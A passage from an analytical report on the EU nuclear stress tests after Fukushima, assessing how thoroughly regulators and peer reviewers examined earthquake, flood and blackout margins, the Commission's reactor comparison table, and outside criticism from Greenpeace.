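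The reviewers still had serious criticisms of Romania. They found little information about cliff edges and weak points, and no evidence that anyone had considered further seismic upgrades. They also found that Romania had not defined a lower level of shaking at which staff must shut the plant down and inspect it. They considered this omission critical because the Vrancea region produces an earthquake above magnitude 7.4 about every 50 years, so the plant will very probably experience one.

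### Countries below the 0.1 g minimum

The European Commission named three countries that did not apply the 0.1 g minimum to their design earthquakes. Lithuania's reactors had already shut down, and its existing and new stores for spent fuel could withstand 0.1 g. The Netherlands was about to start a new seismic study at Borssele that would use that figure. Some German sites used lower values, and the reviewers recommended that the regulator consider adopting the minimum. The Commission did not explain the lower German values, but the likely reason is that earthquakes are rare and weak at those sites. ENSREG's Board acknowledged that even the estimated 10,000-year earthquake was very mild in some countries, but the IAEA recommends a minimum specifically for such places.

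These deviations probably matter less than the French and Belgian flood figures. A modern reactor building is heavy and may withstand much stronger shaking than it was designed for, even if its design value is somewhat below 0.1 g. But showing this requires an assessment of the plant, and only four German plants had a seismic probabilistic safety analysis.

### Why the margin work was so uneven

ENSREG's Board twice suggested that the short deadline might explain the poor work on cliff edges. Operators had about five months, too little for most to complete a full seismic analysis from scratch, and they were free to rely on existing studies and judgement. The deadline can explain why countries did not produce new studies, but since it was the same for everyone, it cannot explain why some already had them. In effect, the stress tests recorded much of what each country had done about earthquakes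 before Fukushima.

The deadline is a weaker excuse for shortcomings in the flood assessments. An operator needs to know the heights of its barriers, doors and vital equipment to do a basic version of the step-by-step exercise. The Board thought the exercise was practicable at the right level of detail, and some countries completed it in the time available.

A lack of agreed methods explains more, though not equally for all three hazards. It is a convincing explanation for weather, because the IAEA published its guidance on meteorological and hydrological hazards on 1 December 2011, a month after the operators had submitted their final reports. Seismic margin assessments and probabilistic analyses were both well established, so the explanation is unconvincing for earthquakes.

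Floods fall in between. The Board believed that ENSREG had been very explicit about raising the water in steps. But in the Belgian version of the specification, FANC did not mention increments and asked only what level of flooding the plant could withstand, where the cliff edges were, and which buildings and equipment the water would reach first. Some operators may have answered a looser question than the reviewers intended, although it is hard to work out what floods first without imagining the water rising. Greens/EFA (2011), the Green group in the European Parliament, had already complained that the specification contained no assessment criteria and no acceptance level for robustness. An operator that found its cliff edge had no common standard for deciding whether it was too close. The Board recommended that WENRA write shared guidance on hazards and margins, and WENRA later did.

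The documents most directly support legal requirements as the explanation for these results. The Board said that results on design bases were good because regulators consistently required them, and that results on margins varied because regulators generally did not require them. The European Commission added that the EU had no formal mechanism for agreeing on technical standards or on how to conduct safety reviews, and that not all member states had implemented the IAEA's guidance on earthquakes and floods. Operators had little reason to study events beyond the design basis if their regulator had never asked about them.

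The lack of a requirement does not entirely clear the regulators, because in many countries they write a large part of the requirements themselves. ASN, for example, could issue binding resolutions to EDF. If a regulator had the power for years to require seismic margin studies and never did, the missing requirement is evidence about its rigor. The regulator deserves less of the blame where only a ministry or parliament could have made the rule. The peer review did not separate countries by who had that power.

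Local geography explains some of the missing flood assessments. At Paks in Hungary, the ground lies above the highest possible level of the Danube, even if a dam breaks, so further calculations of river flooding would add little. The Board accepted arguments of this kind where the evidence was overwhelming. It also noted that all the countries had either dismissed a tsunami as unrealistic or treated other floods as more severe. But many countries discounted higher floods on probability alone, which geography does not justify. Geography also has little bearing on the generic claims about earthquakes.

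The work on the loss of power and cooling is evidence against the possibility that some regulators were simply lax. Practically all countries did the analysis that ENSREG had asked for on that topic, under the same regulators and to the same deadline, and a general unwillingness to look beyond the design basis would have shown up there too. The difference is that operators could calculate hours of battery life or cooling water from information they already had, while earthquakes and weather required specialised studies. The official documents are weaker evidence because, although none of them concludes that regulators were lax, the reviewers had no mandate to grade regulators. The Board called the regulators "highly pro-active" in identifying improvements, but it was relying on their own reports.

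Incomplete analysis of safety margins is also a poor measure of a regulator's rigor because some regulators exposed the gaps themselves. According to the European Commission, reviewers found "no satisfactory evidence" that the United Kingdom's plants could withstand floods beyond the design basis, but the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation had already raised this as a finding in its own national report. In Slovenia, an updated study of the earthquake hazard reduced the margins at the Krško plant, so a regulator that kept the old estimate could have reported larger margins.

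Some known weaknesses had persisted for years. All 17 countries told the reviewers that they reviewed plant safety at least every ten years and reassessed natural hazards each time. Yet in 2011 Tihange was still protected only against a flood expected once in 400 years on average. Either earlier reviews had accepted this, or newer data had recently lowered the estimated return period. In France, eight sites had still not finished the protection work that followed the 1999 flood at Le Blayais, and Le Blayais was one of them. The French Nuclear Safety Authority gave EDF until the end of 2014 to complete it.

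## What the reactor-by-reactor comparison showed about equipment and procedures

On 4 October 2012 the European Commission published a table with a row for each power reactor in the EU, as an annex to the technical paper behind its final report on the stress tests. The trade magazine NS Energy pointed out that this paper compared countries with one another, unlike the country reports published in April. The annex is the closest thing to a league table that the stress tests produced, but it is a poor guide to which regulators were strict.

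### How to read the table

The European Commission's table uses an X to mark which of ten issues and five good practices apply to each reactor. An X under an issue means that the reactor lacked something or that the reviewers recommended a change, while an X under a good practice means that the plant already had the feature. Some marks carry the footnote "Improvement planned". The table leaves out Switzerland and Ukraine but includes reactors that had recently closed.

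| Subject | Columns in the table |
|---|---|
| Issues: natural hazards | Design basis short of the 10,000-year standard (separate columns for earthquakes and floods); design earthquake below 0.1 g; emergency equipment stored without adequate protection; no seismic instruments on site |
| Issues: loss of power and cooling | Less than one hour to restore safety functions |
| Issues: severe accidents | Emergency procedures that do not cover all plant states; severe accident guidelines that do not; no passive protection against hydrogen explosions; no filtered venting; no backup control room |
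| Good practices | Independent alternative heat sink; protected extra layer of safety systems; additional diesel generators; mobile equipment; protected emergency centre |

Six rows illustrate the variety. In a *boiling water reactor*, water turns to steam inside the reactor. In a *pressurised water reactor*, high pressure keeps the water liquid, and this water heats a second circuit, where the steam is made.

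| Reactor | Type | Issues marked | Good practices marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 1, Finland | Boiling water | 0.1 g minimum; under one hour; emergency procedures; severe accident guidelines; hydrogen; backup control room (planned) | None |
| Loviisa 1, Finland | Pressurised water | 0.1 g minimum; emergency procedures; severe accident guidelines; filtered venting | Additional diesels; emergency centre |
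| Forsmark 1, Sweden | Boiling water | Equipment storage; under one hour; hydrogen | Emergency centre |
| Ringhals 2, Sweden | Pressurised water | Equipment storage | Emergency centre |
| Paks 1, Hungary | Pressurised water | Filtered venting | Additional diesels; mobile equipment; emergency centre |
| Doel 1, Belgium | Pressurised water | Filtered venting | Alternative heat sink; extra safety layer; additional diesels; mobile equipment |

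The table does not always match the text it accompanies. For example, the European Commission marked all four Finnish reactors for the 0.1 g minimum, but its summary of findings named only Germany, Lithuania and the Netherlands as exceptions. The Commission had warned in an earlier draft that using the table without the text risked "a biased and incomplete analysis".

### How long a reactor could last without power

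In four reactors, Olkiluoto 1 and 2 in Finland and Forsmark 1 and 2 in Sweden, the fuel could start to heat up only 30 to 40 minutes into a station blackout. The European Commission attributes this to their core cooling systems, which run on electricity. Some other plants, including those in Belgium, also have steam-driven pumps, which can keep feeding water for a while after the power fails. The 30 to 40 minute estimate uses conservative assumptions, so staff might in practice have somewhat longer to respond.

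Losing the ultimate heat sink was less urgent. No country identified it as a cliff edge, because plants that still had electricity could typically be cooled in other ways for at least 72 hours. Power was therefore the limiting factor almost everywhere.

The Commission found that seven countries already had mobile equipment, especially diesel generators, and that most of the others planned to buy it. A mobile generator helps much less at a reactor that can go only half an hour without power than at one that can go several hours, because workers must first bring it to the building, possibly through flood debris, and connect it. The Commission recommended that plants have enough time to respond without relying on organisational measures alone. For these four reactors, that probably meant changing the installed equipment.

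A stronger solution is a *bunkered system*, a second set of pumps, water tanks and small generators in a protected building. It can run for at least 24 hours after the ordinary safety equipment has failed. These systems were standard in certain German reactor designs, so Dutch and Spanish plants built to those designs had them too. All the Swiss plants had them, and the Belgian plants did to some degree.

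### Seismic instruments and written procedures

In its communication to ministers and the European Parliament, the European Commission counted ten reactors without seismic instruments on site. But the plants named in its technical paper add up to eleven operating reactors in the EU: four at Dukovany in the Czech Republic, three at Oskarshamn in Sweden, three in Germany and one at Borssele in the Netherlands. No Ukrainian plant had such instruments either. Without a measurement of the shaking at the plant itself, staff can't easily tell whether an earthquake has exceeded the level at which they should stop the reactor and look for damage. All of these sites planned to install the instruments.

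Gaps in written procedures affected many more reactors. Plants have *emergency operating procedures*, which help staff prevent the fuel from melting, and *severe accident guidelines*, for when it is melting or about to melt. Both should cover shut-down reactors as well as those at full power, because the fuel still produces heat after shutdown and workers may have opened the cooling system for maintenance. At Tihange 3 in Belgium, the operator still had to find a way to refill an open cooling circuit during a total blackout.

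According to the European Commission, only Belgium, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Sweden and Switzerland had both sets of instructions for all reactor states at all their plants. France had them for its 34 smaller reactors but not for the 24 larger ones. Hungary had written them but still had to modify the equipment at three of its four reactors before staff could follow them fully. In most other countries, the severe accident guidelines covered only reactors operating at power. Germany and Spain were still developing theirs for some plants, the UK's needed work to meet international standards, and Ukraine had none yet.

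### Hydrogen and filtered venting

When fuel overheats, its metal cladding reacts with steam and gives off hydrogen. A *passive autocatalytic recombiner* is a box of catalyst plates on which hydrogen combines with oxygen to form water. It needs no electricity or operator, so it is well suited to a blackout. But each unit can remove only a limited amount of hydrogen per hour, and a melting core produces far more than the accidents the plant was designed to handle.

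Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Slovenia, Ukraine and the UK (at Sizewell B, its one pressurised water reactor) had recombiners designed only for less serious accidents. The European Commission noted that nobody had proved that these recombiners would prevent an explosion in a severe accident. Spain had recombiners at only one of its pressurised water plants. All of these countries had studies or plans under way to add more.

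Operators of many boiling water reactors protect them in another way, by filling the containment with nitrogen, which leaves the hydrogen almost no oxygen to burn with. The Commission said this measure was already in place at Olkiluoto and Forsmark, yet it marked both plants in the table as lacking passive protection. The mark is partly defensible, since nitrogen in the containment does not protect the building around it, and the explosions at Fukushima Daiichi happened in the reactor buildings. Still, a reader who saw only the table would wrongly conclude that these plants had no protection.

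*Filtered venting* deals with pressure. If steam and gas threaten to burst the containment, staff release some of it through filters that trap most of the radioactivity. At Fukushima, where workers struggled to vent at all, a working filtered system could have relieved the pressure with a much smaller release. The table and text together give the following picture for 2012:

| Filtered venting | Countries |
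|---|---|
| Installed | Bulgaria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland; Finland at Olkiluoto only |
| Planned | Romania, Slovenia; Belgium for its three oldest reactors, with the others under study |
| Under consideration | Czech Republic, Spain, United Kingdom |
| No plan or schedule | Hungary, Slovakia, Ukraine |

Ukraine's position is unclear, because elsewhere in the same paper the Commission listed filtered venting at all Ukrainian reactors as part of a national improvement programme.

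### Why the number of marks does not rank regulators

Reactors under the same regulator could have quite different issue marks. In Finland, Olkiluoto 1 has six and Loviisa 1 has four, with three in common. The others depend largely on the plant. Olkiluoto 1 has electric cooling pumps and had no backup control room, while Loviisa had no filtered venting. In Sweden, Forsmark 1 has three marks and Ringhals 2 has one. The good practices also depend on the plant, since a country that bought a German reactor often got a bunkered system with it.

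Some marks hardly apply to the reactors that received them. The European Commission marked the UK's gas-cooled reactors for lacking hydrogen protection, although it acknowledged in the text that hydrogen explosions were not a sensitive issue for them.

Totals are even more misleading for a large fleet. EUobserver's *Leaked EU nuclear stress tests reveal hundreds of defects* (2012) reported that most of the defects listed in a draft were in France. France had 58 of the EU's 132 operating reactors, and its rows add up to 192 issue marks. Of these, 110 come from the dispute over how to calculate the 10,000-year earthquake and flood, because one national method was marked as an issue at nearly every reactor. The other 82 concern the storage of emergency equipment and the guidelines for the larger reactors, and in every case the operator planned an improvement. The French total is high mainly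 because the fleet is large and a single regulator and operator treated it uniformly.

### Measures that countries had agreed on decades earlier

More damagingly, the European Commission said in its communication that in "many instances" Europe had yet to complete the nuclear safety measures that countries agreed on after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. This is better evidence about regulators than a count of marks. A regulator can't be blamed for a design it inherited, but if the remedy has been known for 25 years and other regulators have required it, the delay needs an explanation.

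The Commission did not list the measures it had in mind. Hydrogen control, filtered venting and severe accident guidelines are the likely candidates because all three deal with a melted core. The reviewers also treated the first two as recognised ways to protect a containment. Regulators had made a more recent promise on severe accidents, and the European Commission urged them to write WENRA's reference levels on the subject into national law "in response to their previous commitments". Regulators had set these levels themselves, and some had evidently not yet applied them.

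Several countries ran the same Soviet-designed reactor models, which makes it possible to test whether remedies were missing because they did not suit the reactor. Kozloduy in Bulgaria and Temelín in the Czech Republic both had the VVER-1000/320, a large pressurised water reactor. The Kozloduy reactors had filtered venting and the Temelín ones did not, so the design cannot have ruled it out.

The smaller VVER-440/213 gives a similar result for other measures. Paks 1 in Hungary has one issue mark, for filtered venting. Dukovany 1 in the Czech Republic has five, for filtered venting, equipment storage, seismic instruments, severe accident guidelines and hydrogen. Bohunice 3 in Slovakia has three, for filtered venting, severe accident guidelines and hydrogen. The reactor's design may partly explain why all three countries lacked filtered venting on this model, but it cannot explain why Hungary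 was ahead on hydrogen and guidelines.

Cost is a better excuse for lacking filtered venting than for lacking some other measures, because filters and their pipework are expensive and an operator may reasonably hesitate to install them in a reactor that will soon close. Belgium tied filtered venting at its three oldest reactors to the project for running them longer, which fits this reasoning. But national wealth does not explain which countries had filtered venting, since Bulgaria, the poorest member state, had it, while Belgium, Spain and the UK did not. Venting also has technical drawbacks that a regulator might want to study first. For example, the reviewers asked Belgium to consider that pressure inside the containment could fall below atmospheric pressure after venting.

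Guidelines are much cheaper than filters. They require analysis, training and sometimes new equipment, as in Hungary, but any type of reactor can have them. Missing guidelines are therefore the strongest evidence in the table that some regulators had demanded less than others. Even so, a single mark is limited evidence about a regulator, because in France the same regulator and operator had finished the work for one series of reactors and not for the rest. The table also does not show who initiated each measure. For example, Bulgaria's regulator may have demanded the filters at Kozloduy, or the operator may have chosen to install them.

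### Why no plant had to close

The European Commission wrote that practically all nuclear plants needed safety improvements and that the tests had identified hundreds of technical upgrades. It also reported that national regulators had concluded there was no technical reason to shut down any plant in Europe.

These statements are compatible because a regulator orders a shutdown when a plant falls below the minimum level of safety that national law allows, whereas the reviewers were comparing plants with good international practice, which is usually higher. A reactor without filtered venting could still comply with its licence. ASN (2012) concluded both that the plants were safe enough to keep running and that they needed to become more robust against extreme events.

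The Commission could not contradict the regulators on closures because it had no legal power to judge whether a plant should keep running. It also had no nuclear safety inspectors of its own and relied on evidence from operators and regulators. It could report that operators at four reactors would have less than an hour to restore safety functions in a blackout, but no European rule required such reactors to close.

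Every regulator concluded that none of its plants had to close. This is only weak evidence that the plants were safe enough, because each regulator was judging plants it had itself allowed to operate. The conclusion is even less useful for comparing regulators, since a strict one and a lenient one would both have reached it.

### How regulators and industry received the comparison

ENSREG and the Commission jointly endorsed the results of the peer review in April, but by the autumn they openly disagreed. World Nuclear News' *Leaked report sparks stress test debate* describes how a draft of the Commission's report reached newspapers including *Die Welt* and *Le Figaro*, which wrote of "hundreds" of defects. ENSREG's chair, Tero Varjoranta, said that the group had not received the draft, but that some members knew its contents and that it had raised "major problems and concerns". ENSREG had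 spent most of a meeting on 27 September discussing the draft and had agreed on ten points for the final version, including that it should be "accurate and unbiased".

The European Commission's draft, which appeared online, contained inaccuracies. It stated that Dukovany, Borssele, Oskarshamn and the Ukrainian plants were the only ones with seismic instruments on site, but the final version listed them among the plants without such instruments. The final version also added Belgium to the countries that already had mobile equipment, credited Hungary for its guidelines, and mentioned the conservative assumptions behind the figures for Olkiluoto and Forsmark.

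These corrections did not satisfy the regulators. On 5 October, ASN complained that national regulators had played no part in preparing the documents, and that it did not know what method the Commission had used or who had done the work. This criticism is fair, since the table grades individual reactors. ASN also said that the Commission had ignored important recommendations from April, such as those on accidents at several reactors on one site and on rapid help from outside. The table has no column for either, but the Commission discussed both in its text. ASN did not name any reactor that the Commission had marked wrongly.

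The UK's chief nuclear inspector, Mike Weightman, was equally critical of the Commission, but in ONR's *UK chief nuclear inspector's response to European Commission stress test report* (2012) he called the stress test process a valuable exercise that had reinforced the UK's own conclusions. According to World Nuclear News' *Stress tests show room for EU improvement*, he also said that the Commission's communication did not reflect the evidence-based findings, and stressed that regulators must be separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy. He was probably hinting that the Commission, which also makes energy policy, should not act as a regulator.

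The electricity industry objected mostly to the emphasis. In *EC Nuclear Power Plant Assessment Must Paint Fair Picture of Stress*, its European association, Eurelectric, warned of "disproportionate and unbalanced concerns" and wanted more prominence for the finding that no plant had to close. The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, responding to the leaked drafts, said in *Nuclear stress tests* (2012) that large numbers of reactors were deficient in basic ways, and objected that the Commission had not proposed to close any.

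Another of ENSREG's ten points was that the Commission should phrase its report carefully "to avoid undermining public confidence", World Nuclear News reported. Regulators had some reason to worry about this after the press's treatment of the draft. But public confidence in nuclear plants is partly confidence in their regulators, who therefore stood to benefit if the Commission described the gaps gently.

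## What the reviewers' questions and plant visits covered

A peer review that finds few serious problems is reassuring only if the reviewers looked hard for them. ENSREG's Board published statistics on the reviewers' questions, and several official accounts describe the plants the reviewers visited. These records show that the reviewers questioned the national reports fairly closely but did much less to examine the plants directly.

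### Who asked the questions

Reviewers sent in 2,014 written questions during the January 2012 desk review, according to ENSREG. The table below gives the figures for the European Commission and ten countries, with reactor numbers from the Commission's November 2011 summary.

| | Questions asked | Questions received | Reactors in 2011 | Received per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 399 | – | – | – |
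| Ukraine | 175 | 88 | 15 | 6 |
| Germany | 148 | 101 | 17 | 6 |
| Austria | 147 | – | 0 | – |
| Spain | 126 | 175 | 8 | 22 |
| Belgium | 118 | 174 | 7 | 25 |
| France | 108 | 144 | 58 | 2.5 |
| Slovenia | 50 | 139 | 1 | 139 |
| Lithuania | 27 | 62 | 2 (closed) | 31 |
| Denmark | 8 | – | 0 | – |
| Sweden | 7 | 120 | 10 | 12 |

The Commission asked roughly a fifth of all the questions. It had thirteen experts taking part, far more than any country, and they averaged about 31 questions each.

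Eight countries with no plants under review (Austria, Croatia, Denmark, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg and Poland) asked 338 questions, about a sixth of the total. Austria alone asked 147. Another 1,277 questions, or 63%, came from the 17 countries whose own reports were under review. Most of the people in Europe who knew how to read such a report were in these countries, but reviewers with no national report of their own to defend asked only a little over a third of the questions.

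Some countries' experts sent far more written questions than others. ENSREG's list of participants names three reviewers each from Ukraine and Sweden, but the Ukrainians sent 175 questions and the Swedes seven. Denmark's only reviewer sent eight. One of the Swedes was leading the team on loss of power and cooling, which may have left less time for writing questions. Reviewers could also raise points aloud in Luxembourg, which the statistics don't include.

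Some of the questions were probably requests for advice. Ukraine was about to write its first severe accident guidelines, so its experts had good reason to ask how other countries had written theirs. Such questions put little pressure on the regulator answering them.

### Why France received about as many questions as Slovenia

The reviewers examined one national report per country, however many reactors it covered. Among the 16 countries with working reactors, the number of questions varied only about twofold, from 83 for Slovakia to 175 for Spain. France, with 58 reactors, received 144 questions, about as many as the 139 for Slovenia, which has one reactor.

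This was fairly reasonable for equipment, because French reactors come in three standard types and one answer about batteries or pumps could apply to dozens of them. It was less reasonable for natural hazards, because France had 19 sites, each with its own river or coast. ENSREG noted that countries with many plants sometimes gave only summary information in the national report and left the details to the operators' reports. Reviewers of the French report therefore had more sites to cover and possibly less information about each.

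The split by topic makes this more of a concern:

| Topic | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Severe accident management | 931 | 46% |
| Loss of power and cooling | 587 | 29% |
| Earthquakes, floods and weather | 422 | 21% |
| General quality of the reports | 74 | 4% |

Natural hazards were the weakest part of the national reports, yet they drew the fewest questions of the three main topics. ENSREG did not break down each country's questions by topic, but if France received the average mix, about 30 of its questions were about earthquakes, floods and weather, or fewer than two per site.

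This does not prove that the reviewers neglected natural hazards. Severe accident management covers many pieces of equipment, procedures and staffing arrangements, and each can prompt a question. A missing flood analysis may prompt only one, such as why the operator did not analyse progressively higher water levels, as specified. That question could matter more than fifty requests to clarify a diagram, but it counts as only one question in the statistics.

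The question totals are also a poor guide to the quality of the reports. The European Commission had called Slovenia's progress report very comprehensive and praised its technical detail, but found very little detail in Ukraine's. Slovenia's final report drew 139 questions and Ukraine's 88. A full report may give reviewers more to ask about, and different experts may have asked the same question.

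Knowing who questioned whom would be more revealing, since it might show whether regulators went easy on one another. The published totals are not enough to check this because they show how many questions Spain asked and received, but not how many it asked France or France asked it.

The review teams in Luxembourg had little time to hear answers. Each team heard roughly three countries a day, and the average country had 55 written questions on severe accidents alone. In an eight-hour day, that would leave less than three minutes per question, even if the countries gave no presentations. Grouping similar questions must have helped, but some matters still had to wait. In its report on the Netherlands, ENSREG acknowledged that the limited time for each country had made more detailed follow-up necessary, both before and during the country visit.

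### Three or four days in each country

The six review teams had three weeks to cover 17 countries, so most teams had three countries each. They began discussing their draft reports with the regulators by email and telephone before they travelled. The plant visit in each country was meant to provide more information on some aspects of the stress tests.

The European Commission counted 43 reactors on the sites visited in March, about 30% of those operating, though reviewers may have entered fewer. Power Magazine's *EU Member States to Get More Time* (2012) instead gave 38 of the EU's 147 reactors, a total that excludes Switzerland and Ukraine. Business Recorder (2012) used the same figure and listed Ignalina in Lithuania, which had already closed, among the plants visited. World Nuclear News' *Stress tests on the home straight* (2012) reported visits to 34 sites, which is hard to reconcile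 with one plant per country.

Germany's review, for example, took place in Bonn from 19 to 23 March and included a trip to the Grafenrheinfeld plant in Bavaria, where visitors could have the measures under discussion explained on site, according to the German Environment Ministry's *The European stress tests*. In Bonn, the eight reviewers could question the federal ministry, the state regulators, the operators and the technical organisations that advise the authorities.

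At Grafenrheinfeld, the team gathered information on emergency preparedness and on whether specific equipment was available. According to the German Environment Ministry's *Review of European nuclear power plants to be continued* (2012), it did not evaluate the plant as a whole because the European stress test did not include this. The team found that on-site emergency arrangements in German plants were at a high technical level, but recommended organising the emergency guidelines, including training, more systematically. It also recommended that Germany follow international procedures more closely when assessing earthquakes and extreme weather. The ministry stressed that this last recommendation concerned scientific assumptions rather than technical measures.

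On a short visit, reviewers can check whether a mobile generator exists, whether its shed would survive an earthquake, and whether staff know where to connect it, but they don't have time to redo a seismic calculation. They also learn little about other sites, particularly in a large fleet. In March the reviewers visited only one of France's 19 sites, Tricastin, so a defect present at just one French site had about a 1 in 19 chance of being there.

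The European Commission said that the plant visits confirmed the earlier analyses and in some cases led to additional recommendations. The additional recommendations show that reviewers sometimes learned something they had not found in the reports. This is better evidence that the visits were worthwhile than the confirmation is, because the teams looked at only a small part of what the reports described.

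Seventeen visits by eight people, at three and a half days each, come to 476 person-days, or about two working years for one person. Two weeks in Luxembourg for about 70 reviewers add nearly four more years, so the face-to-face part of the peer review took only roughly 1% of the 500 person-years that Jamet estimated for the whole exercise. Reading, drafting and travel would raise the reviewers' share considerably, but operators and national regulators must have done most of the remaining work.

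### The disagreement of April 2012

ENSREG's members met on 25 April to endorse the Board's report. Austria abstained, World Nuclear News reported. In a joint statement the next day, ENSREG and the European Commission called the stress tests and peer review "a rigorous review" of plant safety in the light of Fukushima.

Energy commissioner Günther Oettinger sounded less satisfied when he spoke to journalists the same day. AFP's *Brussels unhappy with Europe nuclear stress tests* (2012) reported that he found the study short on detail and numbers. He wanted reviewers to visit more plants and add more concrete information on aircraft crashes, and said the final report would appear in the autumn instead of the summer. "Soundness is more important than timing," he said in a statement.

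The dispute was milder than the headline suggested. Oettinger said ENSREG had agreed to the additional visits, and the joint statement listed them as part of an action plan. The German Environment Ministry said Germany and other member states had pushed for that plan. Agence Europe's *Results of nuclear stress tests before end of summer* (2012) shows that on 6 March, five days before the country visits began, Oettinger had already moved the final results from the end of June to late summer to ensure their quality, so the delay was not entirely a reaction to the Board's report.

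Oettinger was right that the report was short on numbers, at least for natural hazards, where many countries had not calculated their margins. But more visits would not obviously fix this, because visitors could not work out on site how strong an earthquake a plant could survive if its operator had never done so. The visits could do more to increase the small number of plants that foreign experts had seen, and perhaps to reduce public distrust. ENSREG set up a task force to plan them.

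### Eight more sites in September

Peer reviewers visited eight more sites in September 2012. The European Commission said the visits were meant to teach reviewers more about different reactor types, to let them discuss how countries were carrying out the improvements, and to ease concerns about plants near the borders of other member states. The eight sites included three French plants close to a border, Chooz, Cattenom and Fessenheim, which experts visited between 10 and 13 September. ASN's *Action plan further to the European stress tests* (2012) described the programme as visits to eight sites in six countries to examine how countries were implementing the measures identified in the stress tests.

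Another team went to Sizewell B in the UK. According to ONR's *ENSREG fact-finding mission to Sizewell B* (2012), such visits would inform ENSREG about safety measures in progress and help countries learn from one another. By these accounts, the teams visiting in September mainly followed up on promised improvements and did not redo the analysis that Oettinger had found thin.

The September visits widened the coverage. By October, the European Commission listed 54 of the EU's 145 reactors (37%) as visited, up from 38 reported in April. The 54 included every reactor type in the EU. In its communication to ministers and the European Parliament, the Commission gave a total of 23 sites, which matches one site in each of the 15 EU countries in March plus eight in September, if all eight were in the EU. France had the largest increase, from one visited site to four.

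The September visits probably had little influence on the Commission's overall conclusions. On 28 September, ASN was still waiting for the experts' conclusions to reach ENSREG, but a draft of the Commission's report was already circulating among regulators. The Commission published the final report six days later.

Oettinger's other request, for more on aircraft crashes, led to a seminar on 25 September. Regulators from 18 member states, Switzerland, the United States and Japan discussed the safety aspects of a crash. Three of the 14 EU countries with working reactors did not take part. The seminar let regulators compare approaches, but it could not replace an assessment of how each plant would withstand an impact.

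In October, the Commission said that all nuclear plants had been checked, because the peer review had covered each one through the national reports, the presentations in Luxembourg and further questions during the country visits. No review team had visited the sites of 91 EU reactors, so for those reactors foreign experts relied on what operators and national regulators told them.

ENSREG's Board had been more cautious in April. It wrote that the reports and the peer review could not exhaustively verify whether the plants' safety provisions were complete and adequate, and that the peer review "cannot replace the more detailed work performed by the national regulatory bodies". It recommended that national regulators keep inspecting plants regularly and search more systematically for equipment that did not meet requirements.

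## What outside critics and scholars found

Most of the detailed outside criticism of the stress tests came from Greenpeace, an environmental group that campaigns against nuclear power. It commissioned an engineer and a physicist to check how thorough the tests were. In *Critical Review of the EU Stress Test performed on Nuclear Power Plants*, Wenisch and Becker (2012) reread the national reports plant by plant. In June 2012, Greenpeace's European office condensed their study into a briefing, *Nuclear Stress Tests: Flaws, Blind Spots and Complacency* (2012).

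### Rereading the national reports

Wenisch and Becker examined 13 plants, chosen by Greenpeace, in ten of the 17 countries. For each, they listed the weaknesses that the national report described, those they thought it had ignored, and the foreign reviewers' main conclusions. They worked from documents, so much of their evidence came from the operators and regulators they were criticising. Because Greenpeace picked the plants, the study can't show how common any weakness was across Europe.

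Some of the most alarming material concerned Tihange, the Belgian plant protected only against a 400-year flood. At a flow of about 2,800 cubic metres per second, the Meuse would surround Tihange 1 and enter every building except the one containing the reactor. At 2,900, roughly a 600-year flood, Tihange 1 would also lose the pumps that feed its steam generators. Tihange 2 would lose its own pumps at 3,000, and Tihange 3 would lose its normal cooling before the flow reached 3,300. Staff would then move around the site by boat and depend on a separate emergency water circuit, which they had to set up when a flood threatened. In a 10,000-year flood, the flow would reach 3,488 and the water could stand 1.7 metres above the site.

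Wenisch and Becker took these figures from the national report by FANC, the Belgian regulator. ENSREG had asked every country to work out how rising water would disable its plants, and Belgium was one of the few to do so. Critics who rely on national reports have more to say about countries that disclosed more, so a long list of weaknesses may partly reflect a regulator's candour.

The study also helps explain why Tihange had such weak flood protection. The original designers planned for a flood of about 2,200 cubic metres per second, 20% above the highest on record. Floods in 1993 and 1995 came close to that figure. Engineers then added 20% to the 1995 flood, which raised the figure to 2,615. They did not estimate the 10,000-year flood until the plant's latest periodic safety review. Belgium had responded to a near miss by applying the old method to a larger flood. This suggests that the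 weak protection was due to a lack of rigor by the operator and regulator as well as the low-lying site.

Wenisch and Becker's reading of the Belgian report also shows a gap in the official comparison. FANC reported that the design earthquake for Doel 1 and 2, set in 1985, was 0.058 g. A study after Fukushima raised the estimate to 0.081 g, still below the IAEA's minimum of 0.1 g. Yet the European Commission did not name Belgium among the countries below the minimum, and its table does not mark Doel 1 as below it. The practical effect is probably small, because the operator had checked the plant's equipment against an earthquake of 0.17 g.

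### Weaknesses that the critics said the tests had missed

Greenpeace's more serious charge was that regulators and reviewers had overlooked important weaknesses. The table compares six examples with the official findings, as Wenisch and Becker summarised them. The first three criticisms come from the briefing and the others from the full study.

| Plant | Criticism | Official findings |
|---|---|---|
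| Almaraz, Spain | The regulator did not point out the lack of filtered venting or the weak power supply and cooling | The Spanish report described both, and the reviewers called the lack of venting an important weak point |
| Mühleberg, Switzerland | The tests ignored the risk that debris would block the emergency cooling intake after an earthquake | The reviewers described this risk, and the regulator had already requested another source of cooling |
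| Gundremmingen, Germany | Regulators did not point out that nobody had studied fuel melting in the storage pool | The reviewers listed this as a weak point |
| Mochovce, Slovakia | The national report did not ask whether the fire brigade's buildings would survive a severe earthquake | The reviewers suggested giving priority to strengthening the fire brigade building |
| Temelín, Czech Republic | The regulator assumed that everything else would work during a blackout | The reviewers asked for more analysis of damaged infrastructure and of accidents at several units |
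| Krško, Slovenia | The national report assessed damage to the reactor and to the fuel pool separately, although one earthquake could cause both | No matching recommendation |

Greenpeace was wrong about the first three, and its own longer study contradicts the briefing. At Mochovce, the critics found a real gap in the Slovak regulator's national report, but the foreign reviewers found it too, which supports the peer review.

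The criticisms of Temelín and Krško are stronger. The Czech report explicitly excluded earthquakes, fires and floods from its blackout scenario. That makes it easier to calculate how long the batteries and water would last, but the estimate is too optimistic if the event that cut the power also broke tanks and pipes. ENSREG's specification required operators to consider the loss of power whatever its cause, and the Czech report met this requirement only in a narrow sense.

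Greenpeace recommended closing or phasing out at least one reactor at every plant it examined, while the regulators concluded that no plant had to close. Neither result does much to distinguish strict regulators from lenient ones. Greenpeace did separate urgent cases, such as Mühleberg and Fessenheim, from plants it would close more gradually, but it opposed nuclear power altogether and was very unlikely to endorse any plant.

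### A complaint about Mühleberg

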